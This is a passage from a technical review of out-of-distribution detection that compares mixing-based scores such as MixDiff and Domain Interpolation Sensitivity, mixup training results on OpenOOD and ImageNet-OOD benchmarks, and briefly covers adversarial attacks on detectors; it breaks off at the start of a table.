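Each test input needs N × R extra forward passes through the classifier. The settings tuned for images were N = 14 and R = 7, which add 98 passes. On the CIFAR-100 test, MixDiff began to improve on entropy with only two extra passes, though its score varies more when there are few auxiliary images. Blending the final features adds almost no computation, because the network processes the test image only once.

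The reference images add 15 × 14 × 7 = 1,470 passes per class at the tuned settings. A developer can run these in advance if the auxiliary images are fixed. In the main image tests, the auxiliary images were the other test images in the same batch, so every batch needs new reference blends and an image's score depends on the rest of its batch. Using random ID images instead avoids both problems and worked nearly as well, with an average AUROC of 89.7% for entropy.

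### Domain Interpolation Sensitivity

Gokhale, Feinglass and Yang (2022), in *Covariate Shift Detection via Domain Interpolation Sensitivity*, look for covariate shift, such as a sketch of a horse given to a classifier trained on photographs. Their method, DIS, blends the test image x with a training image xᵢ in small steps:

x̂ = εxᵢ + (1 − ε)x, with ε = 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20

The test image makes up at least 80% of every blend. DIS repeats the blending with 16 random training images and averages the predicted probabilities at each step. The average probabilities for the class that the classifier chose for the unblended image form a curve, and the area under it is the score. A large area means the image probably comes from the training domain.

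The next table shows the calculation for two invented curves. Each step adds a strip whose area is 0.05 times the average of the probabilities at its two ends.

| Image | ε = 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a horse | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.189 |
| Sketch of a horse | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.164 |

For the photograph, the first strip is 0.05 × (0.98 + 0.97)/2 = 0.049, and the four strips add up to 0.189 out of a possible 0.2. The MSP is the same for both images, but the area is smaller for the sketch.

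The area depends on the curve's starting height, which is the MSP, as well as on the sensitivity that the method is named for. With such light blends, the MSP largely determines the area. An image whose curve stays at 0.80 throughout has an area of 0.16, lower than the sketch's, even though blending has no effect on it. Unlike MixDiff, DIS does not compare the input with real members of the predicted class.

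### Results on images and reviews

The image benchmark trains a classifier on one domain and tests whether a score can flag images from the others. For PACS, the classifier learns from photographs and is tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches. For OfficeHome, it learns from real photographs and is tested on art, clip art and product pictures. ColoredMNIST contains colored handwritten digits, and the link between color and label changes. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent, averaged over the unseen domains. GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients.

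| Score | PACS | OfficeHome | ColoredMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.11 / 90.46 | 62.59 / 91.72 | 59.36 / 91.62 |
| Energy | 61.05 / 91.09 | 60.22 / 93.96 | 59.23 / 91.33 |
| ODIN | 59.83 / 91.70 | 60.43 / 93.08 | 59.36 / 91.62 |
| GradNorm | 56.05 / 90.73 | 60.42 / 91.06 | 57.41 / 91.67 |
| DIS | 61.79 / 85.61 | 64.22 / 89.70 | 59.45 / 91.09 |

Gokhale and colleagues describe energy, ODIN and GradNorm as much worse than the MSP on all three benchmarks. None of them had a higher AUROC than the MSP, but the differences were often tiny. Energy was 0.06 points behind on PACS, and ODIN matched the MSP on ColoredMNIST. The results suggest that gains on new classes do not carry over to new styles, but they are weaker evidence that these scores are harmful.

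DIS had the best average on every benchmark, beating the MSP by 0.7 points on PACS, 1.6 on OfficeHome and 0.1 on ColoredMNIST. The paper doesn't report the variation between training runs, so the smaller gains could be chance. Even at its best, DIS accepted about 86% of the shifted images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

The PACS average also hides the results on cartoons, where every score had an AUROC below 50%, including the MSP at 41.59% and DIS at 42.78%. The network was typically more confident about cartoons than about the photographs it was trained on, and blending barely changed this.

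Any detector that judges one image at a time may be bound to do poorly on part of ColoredMNIST. If color agrees with the label in 90% of training images and 80% of images in the first test domain, the two sets contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. A detector that recognized every mismatch between color and label would flag 20% of the test images and 10% of the training images, which gives an AUROC of 55%. The MSP reached 52.25% and DIS 52.42%.

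For text, Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, then tested it on reviews from three other sources. DIS replaced tokens (words or pieces of words) in the test review with tokens from training reviews, one at a time, up to a quarter of the text. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Score | Rotten Tomatoes | IMDB | Amazon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
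| MSP | 79.66 | 67.18 | 61.33 | 69.39 |
| Energy | 78.27 | 67.01 | 60.37 | 68.55 |
| GradNorm | 78.94 | 66.92 | 60.86 | 68.91 |
| DIS | 92.09 | 62.24 | 71.84 | 75.39 |

DIS gained more than 12 points on Rotten Tomatoes and 10 on Amazon, far more than on any image set. On IMDB it lost about five points and did worse than all three alternatives, so the paper's claim that DIS outperforms every method is true only of the average.

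Text length could explain both the large gain and the failure. The number of steps is a quarter of the number of tokens in the review, and the paper does not mention dividing the area by the number of steps. Without that division, DIS gives longer reviews higher scores, which makes them look more familiar. Rotten Tomatoes texts are often a single sentence, while IMDB reviews tend to be long, which fits both results. Scoring the reviews by length alone would show how much of the result depends on blending.

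### A network trained to take blends apart

An earlier method also blends the test input with known examples, but it trains a second network to analyze the blend. *Multi-class Novelty Detection Using Mix-up Technique* (Bhattacharjee, Mandal and Biswas, 2019) calls this the "Segregation Network". In training, it receives a classifier's feature vectors for two training images, along with a blend of those vectors, and learns to output how much of each known class the blend contains. For a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog, with a third class absent, the correct output is (0.6, 0.4, 0).

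At test time, the method blends the features of the test image with the average features of each known class, giving most of the weight to the test image. It takes the largest output for each blend and averages these values to get a score. Suppose the test image has 80% of the weight and the known classes are cat, dog and truck. For a cat, the ideal largest output is 1 with the cat average and 0.8 with each of the others, so the score is 0.87. For an animal outside the known classes, the network should respond only to the class average, which gives a score of 0.2.

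Training includes no examples of new classes, so it does not directly teach the network to give this low output. The design does allow it, because the outputs, unlike softmax probabilities, do not have to add up to one. The network can therefore leave the unknown part of a blend unassigned.

The known classes in the tests were half of the 120 breeds in Stanford Dogs and half of the 256 object types in Caltech 256. The table gives AUROC in percent. Deep Transfer Novelty, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, needs an extra dataset of other classes.

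| Method | Dogs, VGG16 | Dogs, AlexNet | Caltech, VGG16 | Caltech, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier output alone | 76.6 | 70.2 | 82.7 | 78.5 |
| Deep Transfer Novelty | 82.5 | 74.8 | 86.9 | 80.7 |
| Segregation Network | 90.4 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 75.1 |

The gain of nearly 14 points on dog breeds with VGG16 is much larger than MixDiff's average gains over existing scores in its main image tests, which were at most 1.4 points. It was also achieved on new classes that closely resemble the known ones. But with the older AlexNet on Caltech 256, the method did worse than thresholding the classifier's output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that known and new classes were less clearly separated on Caltech 256 and with AlexNet, so the second network seems to depend on good features. Both classifiers are now old, and these tests do not show how the method would compare with MixDiff or KNN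 on a modern one.

### Doubt between known classes, and newer probes

Blending can also measure a classifier's uncertainty about which known class is right. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Mixup Augmentation for Data and Class-Specific Uncertainty Estimation*, blend a test image with training images from every class, subtract the training image's share from each prediction, and measure how much the results differ. This takes 210 blends per image for seven kinds of skin lesion and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. After the method rejected the most uncertain half of the skin images, the classifier was right on all the rest, compared with 91.7% for Monte Carlo dropout, but the test had only 193 images. On CIFAR-100, at the same rejection rate, dropout had the higher accuracy, 95.6% compared with 90.6%. The tests contained no OOD inputs.

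Unlike MixDiff and DIS, that method requires a classifier trained with mixup. Such training could make DIS less useful. A network that followed mixup's rule perfectly would give every blend the matching average of its outputs for the two images. The DIS curve would then be a straight line determined by the unblended prediction and the training images, and the area would add almost nothing to the MSP. Real networks follow the rule only roughly. They may follow it less closely on unfamiliar images, in which case DIS could still help detect those images. The published tests of DIS and MixDiff do not include a mixup-trained classifier.

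The most similar methods from 2025 perturb the test input without blending it with another one. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, share MixDiff's premise that confidence falls more easily on OOD inputs. Their method, PRO, uses gradients to search near the input for the lowest score, roughly the opposite of ODIN's perturbation. They report that PRO outperforms comparable methods on small networks in the OpenOOD benchmark. Its gradients cannot be computed by a user who sees only the model's outputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) measures how far an input must move before the predicted class changes, and *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a single small change to the internal features. The "feature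 mixing" of Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Mahalanobis*, is not mixup, because it combines features from several layers for one image.

### Can one probe serve both kinds of shift?

MixDiff's image tests and the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues cover only new classes, and the MixDiff paper leaves changes of domain to future work. The DIS tests cover only familiar classes in new styles or from new sources. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) describes an earlier refinement of confidence scores that improved detection of both kinds of shift, so a single score can respond to both, but that method did not use mixing.

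A drop in confidence after blending doesn't show whether a new class or a new style caused it. Responding to both is useful only to someone who wants to flag both, and researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a familiar class in a new style. If blending lowers confidence faster for sketches than for photographs, as DIS claims, MixDiff will tend to flag a sketch of a bus because it compares the sketch with photographs of buses. Using labeled sketches as the reference images might cancel the effect of style, leaving only the effect of a new class. That would require examples of each new style in advance, and no published test has tried it.

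## Benchmark results by type of shift

Whether mixing helps or hurts detection depends partly on what a test counts as OOD. In two benchmarks, mixup hardly changed the average detection of new classes from the same source as the known ones. In one of them, it lowered AUROC by 6 to 11 points on images from other datasets, which differ in style as well as content. Full-spectrum tests, which also require a detector to accept altered images of known classes, are much harder. Nobody appears to have run them on a network trained with plain mixup or CutMix.

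### How the common tests are built

One kind of test, common in open-set recognition, holds out some of a dataset's classes during training. For example, *OpenOOD* includes a test that trains a model on six of the CIFAR-10 classes and treats the other four as unknown. All the images come from the same dataset, so the known and unknown ones differ only in content.

The other kind of benchmark keeps the training dataset whole and takes OOD images from another dataset. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists CIFAR-10 against SVHN, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and ImageNet against iNaturalist among the usual pairings. Both CIFAR datasets come from the same collection of tiny web images, so pairing them mainly tests whether a model detects new content. SVHN's house numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in both content and style.

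OpenOOD and its successor, v1.5, sort the OOD sets into near and far.

| Training data | Version | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2022 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, clothing, textures, scenes |
| CIFAR-10 | v1.5 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes |
| ImageNet | 2022 | Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | Textures, handwritten digits, house numbers |
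| ImageNet | v1.5 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet's 1,000 classes. NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images.

Two of the ImageNet sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, moved from near to far between versions. For v1.5, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to define nearness by content with 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them and called the harder ones near-OOD. A later survey, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), still lists both sets as near-OOD. Near-OOD figures for ImageNet are therefore comparable only when they come from the same OOD sets.

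The outliers used in training also changed. In 2022, outlier exposure scored 76.4% AUROC on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10. Its outliers were the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes some images of known classes. In v1.5, the outliers excluded those classes and did not overlap with the test classes, and outlier exposure scored 94.82%.

### The dispute over altered images

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a blurred photograph or a sketch of a known class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* allows corrupted images as OOD test data. Several recent papers redefine the task as failure detection, in which an input counts as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD otherwise.

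The case for this is safety, because a wrong answer can do the same damage whether a new class or bad lighting caused it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a car whose vision system was trained to recognize other cars in daylight. At night the objects are familiar, but the system may perform worse, so a warning would be useful.

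Yang and colleagues, who introduced full-spectrum detection, argue that a classifier is supposed to work beyond its training data, so a detector should tolerate changes in appearance. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call an altered picture of a dog unknown. If a system withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an input, a detector that flags blurred images cancels any progress the classifier has made in recognizing them.

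In both failure detection and full-spectrum detection, the detector should accept an altered image that the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets it wrong, failure detection requires the detector to flag the image, while full-spectrum detection still requires it to accept. The two goals conflict on many images, since an ordinary ResNet-50 classified only 54.35% of the known-class images correctly in the full-spectrum test on ImageNet. In the covariate-shift benchmark used for Domain Interpolation Sensitivity, the detector should flag images in a new style even when the classifier is right.

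The better choice depends on how flagged images are used. If a person reviews them to prevent errors, failure detection is suitable. If the aim is to collect examples of new classes for later training, altered images of old classes are unwanted.

### What full-spectrum tests add

A full-spectrum test uses the same OOD images as an ordinary one but adds altered images to the ID side. In one such test by Yang and colleagues, a network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits should accept house numbers and digits from another handwriting collection, but reject letters and pictures of clothing. On the letters, which share MNIST's plain background, the MSP's AUROC fell from 88.77% in the ordinary test to 32.54% in the full-spectrum test. The network was usually more confident about a letter than about a digit in a new style.

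A score that measures only style, using the means and standard deviations of the network's first-layer outputs, reached 99.79% on the same letters in the ordinary test. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on that test with no information about which digit or letter an image shows.

Their own detector, SEM, tries to subtract style:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

p(x) measures how typical the input's final features are of the training data, and p(xₙ) does the same for the first-layer statistics. If an image has an unusual style but familiar content, both terms fall, so their difference should stay high. The formula assumes that content and style vary independently.

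Mixing plays a small part in SEM. The method fine-tunes the network on artificial examples, made by augmentation such as mixup, and pushes their first-layer statistics away from those of real images. Adding these examples raised AUROC on the digits test from 87.42% to 88.47% for near-OOD inputs and from 68.40% to 69.73% for far-OOD inputs. But SEM did badly in an independent test by Wang and colleagues. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, its AUROC averaged 73.74% on six other datasets and was 42.26% on held-out classes, which is worse than guessing.

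The ImageNet version in v1.5 adds corrupted images (ImageNet-C), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) to the ID side. AUROC on the combined set is the average of the AUROCs for the original and added images, weighted by the number of images in each group. For example, if half the ID images are added ones, and the AUROC is 76% for the originals and 46% for the added images, the combined AUROC is 61%. The MSP's AUROC on near-OOD inputs fell by a similar amount, from 76.02% to 60.79%.

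### Mixing methods in the two versions of OpenOOD

The table gives AUROC in percent for near-OOD and then far-OOD inputs. The v1.5 figures and the 2022 figures for the ordinary network use the MSP. The 2022 figures for the mixing methods presumably do too. A dash means the paper reports no result.

| Version and training data | Ordinary | Mixup | CutMix | PixMix | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
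| 2022, MNIST | 91.5 / 98.5 | 86.1 / 94.2 | 94.0 / 91.4 | 93.7 / 99.5 | – |
| 2022, CIFAR-10 | 86.9 / 89.6 | 85.3 / 86.4 | 87.8 / 90.2 | 93.1 / 95.7 | – |
| 2022, CIFAR-100 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 80.5 / 78.6 | 80.7 / 79.2 | 79.6 / 85.5 | – |
| v1.5, ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | – | – | 82.15 / 90.23 | 84.13 / 90.81 |
| v1.5, ImageNet | 76.02 / 85.23 | – | – | 76.86 / 85.63 | 77.04 / 86.31 |
| v1.5, ImageNet, full-spectrum | 60.79 / 72.32 | – | – | 62.51 / 73.47 | 61.32 / 72.87 |

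In *OpenOOD*'s results, mixup did worse than ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and at most about one point better on CIFAR-100, although the paper said that mixup showed excellent performance. The paper also called data augmentation "the Most Effective Method Type", but this claim depends on PixMix, which averaged 88.8% on near-OOD inputs over the three datasets, compared with 89.0% for KNN on an ordinary network. Each 2022 result comes from a single training run.

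In the same paper's held-out-class tests, augmentation brought almost no average benefit. Over four datasets, ordinary training with the MSP averaged 83.9%, mixup 83.7%, CutMix 82.4% and PixMix 84.1%. Mixup scored 4.4 points lower than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 but 3.2 points higher on Tiny ImageNet.

In v1.5, RegMixup beat ordinary training in all three comparisons, but by at most about one point. PixMix was worse on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200. Changing the score mattered much more than changing the training. On an ordinary ImageNet network, replacing the MSP with ASH, which removes small feature values, raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.23% to 95.74%.

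Zhang and colleagues report that augmentation helps more when combined with a stronger score. This holds for AugMix, which blends altered copies of a single image. Its near-OOD gain on ImageNet grew from 1.47 points with the MSP to 3.99 with ASH. But RegMixup's gain shrank from 1.02 points to 0.28 with the same change of score, and on ImageNet-200 its gain of 0.79 became a loss of 3.00. PixMix with ASH lost 3.57 points on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet.

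Full-spectrum results depend on the score in the same way. SHE compares an input's features with a stored template for each class. With SHE, PixMix raised near-OOD AUROC by 3.8 points and RegMixup by 3.5, but both lowered far-OOD AUROC. With GradNorm, PixMix lowered far-OOD AUROC from 83.49% to 70.00%. The MSP results alone therefore understate how much mixing can harm detection. This may be why Krumpl and colleagues, who averaged over 21 detectors, found RegMixup slightly worse than ordinary training.

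MixOE had an advantage in fine-grained tests but gained little in v1.5. On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, it scored 88.73%, compared with 88.03% for ordinary training and 94.82% for outlier exposure.

Methods other than mixing have also achieved high scores on the benchmark recently. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, which matches images to text. With ImageNet as the training data, its detector reached an AUROC of 84.16% on NINCO and 96.74% on textures. The best near-OOD average in v1.5 was 82.16%, from AugMix with ASH, although that average also includes SSB-hard. NINCO remains difficult, and the CLIP detector's FPR95 on it was 60.90%. The same method separates CIFAR-10 from handwritten digits perfectly, so that pairing is now too easy to rank good detectors.

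### What the scores respond to

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a test set with new content in the same style as ImageNet. They started with ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet, and removed ImageNet's classes along with any broader or narrower categories. They also removed all living things, because the category system handles them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not listed as a parent of "cattle". After 26 hours of checking by hand, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

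The table gives their AUROCs in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the third column, the detector should accept renditions of known classes and flag new classes. The last column reports failure detection, so misclassified ImageNet photographs also count as OOD.

| Score | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD |
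|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| MLS | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 | 55.0 |

MLS and energy, which depend on the size of the logits, beat the MSP by about three points on OpenImage-O but by less than one on ImageNet-OOD, where the new classes come from the same source as the old ones. They are also more likely than the MSP to rank a painting of a known class as less familiar than a photograph of a new class.

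MLS ranks the new classes in ImageNet-OOD almost exactly as the MSP does. Its small gain comes from giving higher ranks to ImageNet photographs that the network has misclassified. This improves new-class detection but worsens failure detection, where the MSP does better.

Another experiment used networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar inputs, so every AUROC should be close to 50%. This held on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred images as OOD and classified noisy ones as ID. The detectors' scores can therefore depend on an image's appearance even when the network has learned nothing.

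KNN is one of the scores that mixup damages least, but it is not a good detector of similar new classes at ImageNet scale. On ImageNet-OOD it reached 59.3%, the lowest of the nine scores tested. In v1.5, KNN also trailed the MSP on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, 71.10% to 76.02%, but led on far-OOD inputs, 90.18% to 85.23%.

### A mixup test that separates the two kinds of shift

Wang and colleagues give further evidence that logit size responds mainly to style, using large-scale tests that count altered images as inputs to detect. On an ordinary ResNet-50, switching from the MSP to energy raised AUROC from 80.53% to 87.04% on ImageNet-R and from 64.63% to 68.05% on ImageNet-C. Averaged over four tests with new classes, AUROC barely changed, at 80.68% for the MSP and 80.65% for energy.

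If mixup mainly removes information carried by the size of the logits, it should harm detection more on images from other datasets than on held-out classes. Wang and colleagues tested both types of shift with ResNet-18 networks, averaging five runs. They used six other datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes, and four held-out tests with CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet classes. All figures are AUROC in percent.

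| Score | Other datasets: ordinary | Other datasets: mixup | Held-out classes: ordinary | Held-out classes: mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.41 | 87.82 | 88.90 | 89.11 |
| MLS | 94.38 | 86.57 | 90.32 | 90.65 |
| Energy | 94.53 | 83.48 | 90.34 | 90.59 |

The results fit the prediction. When the out-of-distribution inputs came from other datasets, mixup lowered AUROC by 5.6 points for the MSP, 7.8 for MLS and 11.1 for energy. When they came from held-out classes, AUROC rose very slightly for all three scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixup hurts both tasks because it reduces the largest logits, but their averages show harm only for inputs from other datasets.

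The pattern is plausible but not yet established. The held-out tests use different networks, some trained on as few as four classes, so the number of classes could explain part of the contrast. Pinto and colleagues also found that mixup lowered AUROC by 4 to 5 points for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, although both datasets come from the same collection.

The ImageNet comparison by Krumpl and colleagues gives some support to the idea that the choice of training recipe matters most for inputs that differ clearly from the training data. The category of OOD input explained 34% of the variance in AUROC, more than any other factor. The networks and detectors differed least on near-OOD inputs, where nearly all of them did poorly. Leaving out the near-OOD sets raised the share of variance explained by the pairing of network and detector from 21% to 33%.

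*Informed Mixing* tested Attentive CutMix, which uses a pretrained network to choose the patches it pastes, on held-out classes. Attentive CutMix scored 74.32% on CIFAR-10 and 64.52% on Tiny ImageNet, worse than the 82.83% and 67.5% that ordinary training reached in the paper's own runs with the largest logit as the score. The paper reports those runs separately, and its table shows a benefit for Attentive CutMix because it lists ordinary training at only 67.7% and 57.7%.

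In Wang and colleagues' tests on small images, outlier exposure averaged more than 98% on the other datasets. In their large-scale tests, with scene photographs as outliers, it averaged 80.81% on new classes, compared with 84.05% for ordinary training. They attribute the high small-image score largely to training outliers that resembled the test images. MixOE and diverseMix, which mix outliers, also depend on a collected set and could have the same weakness.

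### Test sets with faults

Some OOD sets contain known classes. Yang and colleagues found "pastry dough" in ImageNet-O and a species of agaric mushroom in the Species dataset, although ImageNet has classes for dough and agarics. OpenOOD used both sets as near-OOD data in 2022. Other OOD classes have different names from ImageNet classes but look the same. For example, nearly every picture of an aqualung in ImageNet-21K shows a scuba diver, which is an ImageNet class.

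Suppose 10% of the images in an OOD set show known classes in an ordinary style. A detector that judges content perfectly can do no better than chance on those images, so its AUROC is 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A detector that recognizes a quirk of the OOD set, such as its image compression, could score 100%. Including these images therefore lowers the better detector's score and can rank it below the worse one.

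The makers of NINCO selected its images by hand to avoid this problem. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. Yang and colleagues warn that NINCO and OpenImage-O may still differ from ImageNet in style because their makers gathered the images differently.

Version 1.5 leaves out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because of a different fault. Resizing left obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. Mixup's AUROC was below 60% on both resized sets in the original CutMix experiment, and the mixup network's response to the artifacts may explain part of that drop.

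The fault does not explain the losses Wang and colleagues measured. Their six datasets also include resized LSUN, but excluding it changes mixup's average loss by less than one point for MSP, MLS and energy. The exclusion matters more for ODIN, which fell from 96.16% to 55.94% on that set.

ImageNet-O consists of images selected because they had fooled a ResNet-50, so it also penalizes that network, and the MSP in particular. This makes it a poor basis for comparing a new training method with an ordinary ResNet-50, as Pinto and colleagues did for RegMixup.

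### Combinations that remain untested

The v1.5 paper does not include plain mixup or CutMix, and neither appears to have any full-spectrum results. PixMix and RegMixup have published full-spectrum results on ImageNet, but the v1.5 paper doesn't report any for them on CIFAR. It also tests no outlier-based method on the full ImageNet, because suitable outliers that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find. MixOE therefore has no result there for any kind of shift.

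Wang and colleagues tested mixup only on small images. Their large-scale tests, which most clearly separate new classes from altered images, cover only ordinary training, outlier exposure and one open-set method. The ImageNet-OOD results average over networks and do not compare training recipes, so they cannot show how mixup affects detection when only the content is new.

Much of this could be tested without new training. Krumpl and colleagues already have ImageNet networks trained with mixup, CutMix, PixMix and RegMixup, which could be run on ImageNet-OOD and the full-spectrum sets.

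## Inputs that fool the detectors

An unfamiliar input can get past a detector because it happens to share features with a known class, or because someone has altered it to evade detection. Mixup training offers little protection against accidental resemblance, and researchers have hardly studied how mixing methods handle deliberate changes. In the fullest published test, MixDiff reduced the damage from altered inputs, but its AUROC with the entropy score still fell to 55% or less.

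### A classifier learns only what separates its classes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot reliably detect new ones. A network that tells cats from dogs needs only the features that differ between them. If an airplane has one of the features that mark a cat, the network may confidently label it a cat, although the two look nothing alike.

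The argument covers both main families of scores. Scores such as the MSP and entropy measure doubt about which known label fits, while scores such as Mahalanobis measure distance from the training features. Neither family measures the probability that an input came from a different source.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

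Networks can also be unsure how to label familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and networks are less certain about them than about other ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues found that logit-based scores separated these photographs from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. In the opposite failure, networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

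A test on text is less convincing. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, a language model that classifies the logical relation between two sentences accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so accepting its examples may be correct.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much error no detector could remove. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector could not do, and called its remaining error irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, this error was above 5% for the largest version of DINOv2. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one cannot.

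Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. However, the best directions for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose them without knowing which OOD inputs the detector will receive.

### What mixup changes, and what it leaves open

Li and colleagues do not test mixup, but a simple case shows how far it could help. Suppose the cat-dog network relies on one feature t, a weighted sum of pixel values that equals 0 for dogs and 1 for cats. A blend of 30% cat and 70% dog has t = 0.3, and mixup trains the network to output 30% cat for it. Ordinary training sets no target at t = 0.3, so the network may be confident there.

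Mixup can therefore lower confidence on an unfamiliar input that falls between the classes. An airplane with t = 1 falls where the cats are, and both networks will classify it as a cat. An airplane with t = 1.5 lies beyond every blend, where mixup sets no target either. This lack of targets may contribute to the failures on noise images described earlier.

Artificial outliers made from training images only partly solve this problem. Blends of cats and dogs don't show a network any new kinds of object, such as airplanes, and it can learn to reject them because they look like double exposures. Collected outliers add new content, but Li and colleagues found that these help only with similar inputs. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third, "unseen" class. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unseen, but failed on hamsters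 and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Outlier exposure also lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. Li and colleagues did not test MixOE, which raised accuracy on unaltered images in its original experiments.

Blending pixels could in principle let MixDiff detect differences between images that are absent from their final features. Two images with identical features may still produce different outputs when another image is blended into their pixels, because each blend passes through the whole network. The version of MixDiff that blends features cannot separate such a pair, since identical features give identical blends. In the published tests, the two versions improved detection by about the same amount, so there is no evidence yet that blending pixels recovers the missing information.

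### Why detectors often work anyway

The best reply to Li and colleagues, which they partly concede, is that these detectors do well on many benchmarks. For example, when Yao and colleagues applied plain mixup to collected outliers, AUROC was above 97% with either CIFAR dataset as the training data. A score does not have to measure novelty directly if it usually changes with novelty. A classifier with 1,000 classes also needs many more features than one that separates cats from dogs, and Li and colleagues agree that training on many classes generally improves detection.

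Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced an AUROC of 32.6% to a class that the network had been trained on but the benchmark counted as OOD. Correcting this raised the AUROC to 91.1%. The paper presents its finding as complementary to the argument of Li and colleagues, because the conceptual limit they describe would remain even on a benchmark without such errors.

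The reply is convincing for inputs that resemble the benchmark's OOD sets. It is weaker for other inputs, because the features that expose one kind of OOD input may be useless for another. Good averages show that coincidences like the cat-like airplane are uncommon in the sets tested, but not how common they will be in use.

### Deliberate changes in two directions

An attacker can produce such failures on purpose, with changes to the pixels that a person would not notice. There are two ways to attack a detector:

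- The attacker alters an OOD input so that the detector accepts it. The classifier's meaningless answer then goes through as if it were reliable.
- The attacker alters an ID input so that the detector flags it. Enough false alarms can make a system unusable or lead its operators to ignore the warnings.

Both differ from the usual adversarial attack, which makes a classifier confuse one known class with another. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) argues that a detector should treat images altered in that way as ID, because a slightly altered cat is still a cat, but Lee and colleagues designed their Mahalanobis score to flag them. A method's success against attacks on the classifier is therefore little evidence that it will withstand attacks on the detector.

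Attackers can make standard detectors accept out-of-distribution inputs or reject in-distribution ones. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* found that ODIN, Mahalanobis and outlier exposure all failed badly, even when the changes to the inputs were very small. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) describes an experiment in which a simple attack cut the AUROC of a Mahalanobis score by about 57%. Mahalanobis held up well after mixup training in the CIFAR-10 comparison, but that does not protect it against an attacker.

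The main remedy is to add altered ID images and altered outliers to the training data. The survey lists an AUROC of 92.69% for one such method when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) proposes a separate detector trained on similar principles, for which the survey lists 69.30% at a limit of 8/255. According to the survey, training on altered images often lowers accuracy on ordinary ones.

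### Mixup and attacks on the classifier

The evidence on mixup training concerns classification. Chun and colleagues attacked their networks with a single-step method, which calculates only one change to the image. The table lists the resulting classification errors beside the detection errors for unaltered OOD inputs. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Training | CIFAR-100: error under attack | CIFAR-100: OOD detection error | ImageNet: error under attack |
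|---|---|---|---|
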